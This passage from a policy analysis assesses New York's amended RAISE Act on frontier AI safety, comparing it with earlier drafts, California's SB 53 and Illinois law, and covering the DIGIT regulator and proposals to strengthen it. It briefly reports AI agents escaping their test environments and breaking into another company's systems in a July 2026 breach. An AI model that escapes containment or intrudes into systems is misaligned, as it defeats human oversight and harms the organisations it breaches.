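A regulator funded by the companies it regulates could become too friendly to them. But DFS already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, and an AI developer can't choose a more lenient office or legally withhold its payment. Companies might lobby to keep DIGIT's budget small, since they pay for any increase. However, the legislature can approve an increase more easily when it doesn't use taxpayers' money. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, welcomed the proposal for DIGIT as "forward-thinking", so at least some of the industry did not expect a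 hostile regulator.

The shortage of AI expertise is a more serious problem. A compliance lawyer can check whether a framework covers all ten required subjects, but a technical specialist is needed to judge whether the framework's tests would detect a dangerous model, or whether a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office's entire $10.4 million budget would buy about 4 percent of one 10^26-operation training run at the median advertised H100 price in October 2026, and the office will compete for specialists with companies that can afford many such runs.

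Hochul opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) at Binghamton University, a public university, on the same day as the portal. The center will test AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae. The New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* gives its funding as a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from the state university system. So unlike DIGIT, the center does not depend on fees from the companies whose work it reviews.

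ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that 80 experts will take part in the center, using computers from the Empire AI consortium. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Morrisett cited preventing AI agents from escaping their test environments as an example of the center's work. Such an escape led to the Hugging Face breach in July.

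Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out a possible weakness in the center, which can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act does not give the center's researchers access to unreleased models, so they could not have examined the research model involved in the July breach.

The amended law may allow a partial solution. Binghamton University is part of the state university system, so it is arguably one of the "other governmental entities" with which DIGIT may share incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its researchers could then see confidential information about models that the public has never used. The limits on access to the summaries would make it harder to justify sharing them with the center's two interim directors, who both work for private universities.

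## Was the law gutted or strengthened?

The amended law is weaker than the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 and stronger than the Redline, the replacement Hochul proposed that December. It also goes further than California's SB 53 on most of the points where the two differ. People arguing about the law often mix up these comparisons. The American Prospect's phrase "completely gutted", for example, described the Redline. Eight days later, Hochul signed the bill on terms that restored some of what the Redline had removed.

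### Reactions to the Redline

Hochul sent lawmakers the Redline on 9 December 2025, and reporters had its contents within days. The subheading of the Prospect's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul Caves to Big Tech* (2025), published on 11 December, described the bill as "completely gutted". In the article, Dayen wrote that the governor had substituted language favored by interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the text, called the June 2025 bill's restrictions the toughest in the nation and described the Redline as an attempt to narrow them.

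The sponsors were just as critical. Fox News reported that Bores blamed pressure from the technology industry. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure".

Most details in these reports match SB 53, which the Redline copied almost word for word, but some are misleading. Dayen contrasted a protocol that developers had to follow with a framework that only described their general approach, but SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explained when California adopted it.

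Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* listed security incident reporting among the removed requirements. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the Redline gave developers 15 days to report incidents. Axios' unnamed source may have meant incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model, since SB 53 mostly leaves those out.

### Reactions to the deal

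Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators had won back the 72-hour deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. City & State credited them with the shorter deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new state office, but called the result "watered down". Four days after the signing, The Verge published *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

The sponsors called the same deal a victory. Gounardes told City & State, "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores said "we moved it beyond SB 53" and that they had shown California's law was not a ceiling. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that had campaigned for the bill, called the signing "a key victory" over the industry's lobbying.

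| Verdict | Speaker or outlet | Text described | Implied comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completely gutted" | The American Prospect | Redline | June 2025 bill |
| Little different from a veto | Unnamed source quoted by Lapowsky | Redline | No New York law |
| "Watered down" | City & State | December agreement | June 2025 bill |
| "Defanged" | The Verge | December agreement | June 2025 bill |
| "Strongest law in the country" | Gounardes | December agreement | Other states' laws |
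| "Beyond SB 53" | Bores | December agreement | SB 53 |
| "A key victory" | The Tech Oversight Project | Signed law | Defeat of the bill |

Someone could accept all seven verdicts without contradiction, except perhaps "strongest law in the country".

### The critics' best case

The amendments deleted the only rule in the June 2025 bill that could keep a dangerous model from the public. Nearly all the remaining duties concern plans, reports and statements. The attorney general also lost the express power to ask a court to enforce those duties.

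Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, wrote that Hochul had turned the nation's leading framework into something like California's. Edwards added that companies now need only include a warning about unsafe models in their safety plans, but the amended law does not require even that warning.

Critics also object to how the change came about. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the Redline, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen the text told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

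That is one person's guess. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations had no effect on government decisions. The money also did not all come from one side, since Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul. Dayen's sources suggested that she had let the bill sit on her desk for months to collect donations from both supporters and opponents. Heavy lobbying was followed by a rewrite that the lobbyists mostly wanted, which is suspicious but does not establish the governor's motive.

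Universities joined the opposition through the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions. Field reported that the group had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. That is far less than the $100 million that Leading the Future and its affiliates had promised to spend on the midterm elections.

The AI Alliance had called the June 2025 bill "far more onerous" than any established framework in the world. That was an exaggeration, because the European Union's AI Act already allowed larger fines for the biggest companies and let regulators withdraw a model from the market. The claim was closer to the truth when the bill was compared only with the laws of other American states.

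San Francisco Public Press criticized how the bill's sponsors presented the result. The sponsors' press release of 19 December promised "nation-leading protections" and did not mention the last-minute deal, in which lawmakers had agreed to give up tougher terms. The release, on the New York State Senate's website, did include the deal's $3 million penalty for repeat violations.

The Public Press reported in 2026 that delaying the start date to January 2027 would leave California with the only law of this kind for at least nine more months.

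### The best case for the deal

The sponsors' strongest argument is that they were negotiating with a governor who could veto the bill, while much of the industry opposed any such law. Several trade associations had opposed even California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster reported that the Chamber of Progress sent California lawmakers a letter against it and that the Consumer Technology Association asked Governor Newsom to veto it. New York's law now has a shorter reporting deadline and a higher maximum fine than SB 53.

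Leading the Future had attacked the June 2025 bill as part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. The amended law reduces that problem but does not remove it. Hochul called the result "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC had made much the same argument for the Redline, telling reporters that alignment would help create "a de facto national standard".

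*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the final text. It calls the law "another unique state standard" because of provisions such as the 72-hour deadline. Both descriptions are defensible. New York and California use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, so a company does not need two different safety plans. It does need to track two deadlines, though meeting New York's will normally satisfy California's. I see nothing in either law that forbids what the other requires.

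OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said he still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews. The companies' support is poor evidence of whether the law is weak or strong, because both already had to comply with SB 53 and the deal required only modestly more.

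Not all supporters claimed the job was finished. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, applauded New York and California but said their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Bores called California's SB 53 "merely a first step", which describes the amended RAISE Act nearly as well.

### Compared with the June 2025 bill

Compared with this baseline, the amendments watered down the law. They removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, gave low-revenue labs lighter duties and excluded most near misses from incident reports. Developers also no longer have to keep detailed records of their tests.

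"Defanged" describes the changes to the penalties and the ban, but not to the whole law. The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold, added loss of control to the definition of catastrophe, broadened the rule against misleading statements and created a regulator. Someone who thinks public information and a specialist office will do more good than a vague prohibition could prefer the amended law. I don't find that view persuasive for the most dangerous models, because information alone does not keep them off the market, but it is reasonable for other models.

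The amended law requires a large frontier developer to have a published safety plan at all times, while the June 2025 bill tied publication to deployment. Andrews noted that developers no longer have to publish their plans before releasing a model, but this loss matters less than it seems. A lab with $2 billion in revenue that begins training its first frontier model in March needs a published plan in March, even if it does not intend to release the model until December.

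Opponents of the June 2025 bill did not get everything they wanted either. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the bill for giving the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over what counted as an unreasonable risk and leaving the legislature little say in how safety standards developed. The amendments deleted the unreasonable-risk test but gave a state office the power to add reporting requirements by rule. For someone worried mainly about executive power, this is at best a partial improvement.

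### Compared with the Redline

The deal is stronger than the Redline, but the gains were uneven. Legislators restored the full 72-hour deadline, though for a shorter list of incidents. They restored $2 million (about 7 percent) of the $29 million that the Redline would have cut from the maximum penalty for repeat violations, and none of the $9 million it would have cut from the maximum for first violations.

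They also obtained more detailed safety plans and a new state office with broader authority than California's, which Gounardes singled out as a gain. They did not get back the release ban, the training-cost test or the clause on distillation, so the harshest reports about the Redline are still right about its largest deletion.

Lapowsky's sources said the Redline went further than some of the industry had asked. They told her that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June 2025 bill's wording to SB 53's during negotiations, but that Hochul's proposal did not reflect those preferences. Dayen cited a Tech:NYC representative who wanted the bill to look more like California's. The two accounts are compatible, since a group can want a bill to move toward another state's law without copying it exactly.

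### Compared with SB 53

Bores's claim that the deal went beyond SB 53 is accurate. New York's law is stricter than California's on deadlines, penalties for repeat violations and registration, and its regulator can demand more information without a new statute. California's law still has several provisions that New York's lacks.

| Subject | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
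| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large developers must run one | Not required |
| Yearly review of the law's definitions | Yes | No |
| Plan for public computing | CalCompute, a proposed public cloud cluster | None in the act |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes |
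| Regulator can add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The missing cloud cluster is not much of a loss, because New York already supports shared computing for researchers through Empire AI.

#### What the missing whistleblower rules would have done

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a serious danger or a violation of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

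Large developers in California must also run an anonymous reporting process and give the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation. The protections cover employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Every year, the company must notify these employees of their rights and have them acknowledge the notice.

Bores defended dropping the whistleblower section by arguing that existing labor law covered most of the same conduct, and he was largely right about retaliation. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law bars employers from punishing a worker who tells a supervisor or public body about conduct that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Since 2022, it has also protected former employees and many independent contractors.

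Suppose an engineer in a lab's New York billing department learns that the company has hidden a fatal incident, and the company fires her for telling the attorney general. Section 740 could protect her, even though her job doesn't involve assessing risk. SB 53's special rules might not protect a billing engineer in San Francisco, who would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

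Section 740 has weaknesses that SB 53 was designed to address. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. The section does not require an anonymous channel or monthly updates, and it does not expressly ban contracts that stop people from speaking. A safety researcher who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may stay silent for fear of a lawsuit, even one she would eventually win.

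The omission probably affects few people for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where SB 53 already covers safety staff. It could matter more to a lab that put its safety team in New York. It also removes a source of information from a regulator that cannot inspect companies and depends on what they choose to report.

### Does copying California add anything?

Lapowsky made the main argument that copying SB 53 adds little. She compared the Redline with the technology industry's campaign to pass similar privacy laws in many states. Copying a privacy law makes a difference, she argued, because people in one state have no rights under another state's law. SB 53 instead imposes duties on companies, and New York's law would cover the same companies. She concluded that copying it was "largely redundant", except that New York's attorney general could punish violators.

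This was a mostly fair description of the Redline. A transparency report that a company publishes for California is available to everyone, so New Yorkers gain nothing from a second copy.

The amended law adds a shorter deadline than California's for reporting critical safety incidents, which can help both states. Suppose a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027. It must report to New York by noon on 4 March but has until 16 March to report to California. Because New York may share incident reports with other governments, California officials could learn of the incident 12 days before that state's deadline.

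New York's attorney general could also act as a backup if California's were short of staff, judged a case differently or lost a lawsuit over SB 53. That backup has practical value because the White House executive order of December 2025 called for the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, according to Andrews. A judgment against California would not automatically strike down New York's law, although judges in New York might find the reasoning persuasive.

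A second state law provides only limited insurance. Congress could override both laws at once. New York also copied California's definition of an incident, so a second office does not help with events that neither state requires developers to report, such as a model theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Dayen predicted a different harm. He wrote that a weak New York law might make federal efforts to override state AI rules "obsolete", because the industry would have gotten what it wanted in the states. That did not happen. When Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, Wiley still described the law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal framework.

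### Compared with a veto

A veto would have left New York with no frontier AI law, but the companies would still have had to comply with California's SB 53. The amended act therefore does more than a veto would have done, but only by adding a second enforcer, a shorter deadline and other provisions that California's law lacks.

It is unclear what would have happened if Hochul had done nothing. Andrews wrote that the bill would have died by pocket veto if she had not acted by the end of the year. But under New York's constitution, an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, excluding Sundays, unless the legislature's adjournment prevents the governor from returning it. Axios reported a ten-day deadline running from 9 December, which fits the rule for a legislature still in session. If that rule applied, the June 2025 bill would have become law in full without her signature, so Hochul had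 to reach a deal or veto it to prevent that.

The legislature could also have tried to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill 58 to 1. But New York's legislature rarely overrides governors, and votes to defy the leader of one's own party are harder to win than votes to pass a bill.

Another objection is that the deal may have used up the political will to pass a stronger bill. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, public concern about AI was much greater than in December 2025. If no law had passed, its sponsors might have won a stronger one in 2026. But they might also have won nothing, and the existing law did not stop them from trying again.

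### "The strongest law in the country" a year later

When Gounardes made the claim, California's SB 53 was the only comparable state law. New York's version was stricter on more points, so the claim was defensible for the text he had negotiated. It was less convincing about what companies had to do, because SB 53 took effect two weeks later and the amended RAISE Act would not apply for another year.

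Illinois now has its own law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it has similar requirements to New York's but adds independent audits of safety compliance. The audits are to take place annually from 2028. New York's bill also had an audit requirement, but lawmakers dropped it before the vote in June 2025.

Audits address the weakest part of the New York law, which is that nobody outside a company has to check the framework it writes, the tests it runs or its summary of the results. Suppose a developer's framework promises 12 tests for each model, but its staff run only nine and don't disclose it. An independent auditor in Illinois would have a good chance of noticing, while New York would have to learn about it from a tip, an investigation or a voluntary admission.

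New York has some advantages, such as an office funded by the companies it supervises and the power to add reporting duties. Which state has the stronger law depends on whether one puts more trust in New York's regulator, which works without auditors, or in Illinois's auditors and less flexible law. Illinois is ahead on checking whether companies keep their promises, so calling New York's law the "strongest in the country" now requires at least that qualification.

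With very little added burden on large developers, DIGIT could also require them to send it the audit reports they already commission to comply with Illinois law. New York would then get much of the benefit of audits without a new statute, although DIGIT would face the same confidentiality problem as with other reports it required by rule.

By September 2026, officials in both New York and California were considering measures well beyond SB 53. Hochul suggested that month that New York might need AI "kill switches," which SB 53 does not require. According to Edwards, she was following California's lead.

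In December 2025, one of Lapowsky's sources feared that copying SB 53 in New York would turn a law "always meant to be a floor" into a ceiling. Developments in 2026 partly settled that argument, because SB 53 became a common starting point that states have added to, and Illinois went beyond it within a year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes California, New York and Illinois, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

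AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to begin there, but a weaker one to leave the incident definition as it is, because a transparency law works only if the authorities hear about failures before someone dies.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

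Legislators were discussing further AI rules before Hochul signed the chapter amendment. Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (January 2026) reported that they had ambitious plans for the year after earlier bills had been watered down.

By September the governor had joined them. While announcing her choice of deputy director for the RAISE Act, she said she would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the law, according to WRFA. She also raised the idea of a kill switch. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) also reported that the state could require such safeguards. Edwards called this "a significant about-face".

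Later events help explain the change. In December 2025, Hochul worried about broad obligations on developers. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and Congress had still not passed a law. She criticized the Trump administration for ignoring AI safety and accused leaders who did not take regulation seriously of abdicating their responsibility. When the registration portal opened in November, she said New York was building a national model for AI regulation, Infobae reported. She did not commit to a particular bill in any of these statements.

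The RAISE Act 2.0, which Gounardes and Wright introduced in late October, would restore several provisions that lawmakers gave up in the earlier negotiations.

| Lost provision | Under the RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases | Court orders could restrict a model's deployment |
| Express power to seek court orders | Restored |
| Coverage based on spending | Restored, at more than $1 billion over three years |
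| Maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million | Replaced by fines for each day of a violation |
| Reports before anyone comes to harm | Partly restored, for significant increases in risk |
| Independent audits, dropped before June 2025 | Restored, with state-licensed examiners |

StateScoop explains that the new spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released products. It would leave out some companies that the June 2025 bill covered. A lab that has spent $300 million training one frontier model and little else would have been a large developer under that bill, but its spending is far below the new test's $1 billion threshold.

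In other respects the proposal goes further than the bill Hochul rewrote. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The June 2025 bill could keep a dangerous model from being used but did not let the state slow its training. Companies would also have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated and, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, assess their risks every 90 days. A senior officer would have to certify the filings, according to PYMNTS.

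Ben Snyder of Encode, which advocates for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the provision for examiners was among the most important. He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only a few days and limited access to company information. He wants examiners with enough technical background to test companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

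Snyder's example is a better argument for the examiners than for the limits on computing. The breach showed that outsiders need more access and more time. Deciding when to restrict a company's computing is much harder, and DIGIT would have to do it with a small staff and a budget that is tiny by the industry's standards. A court would at least hear both sides before restricting a model.

The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January 2027. If both houses pass it, Hochul could ask for another chapter amendment.
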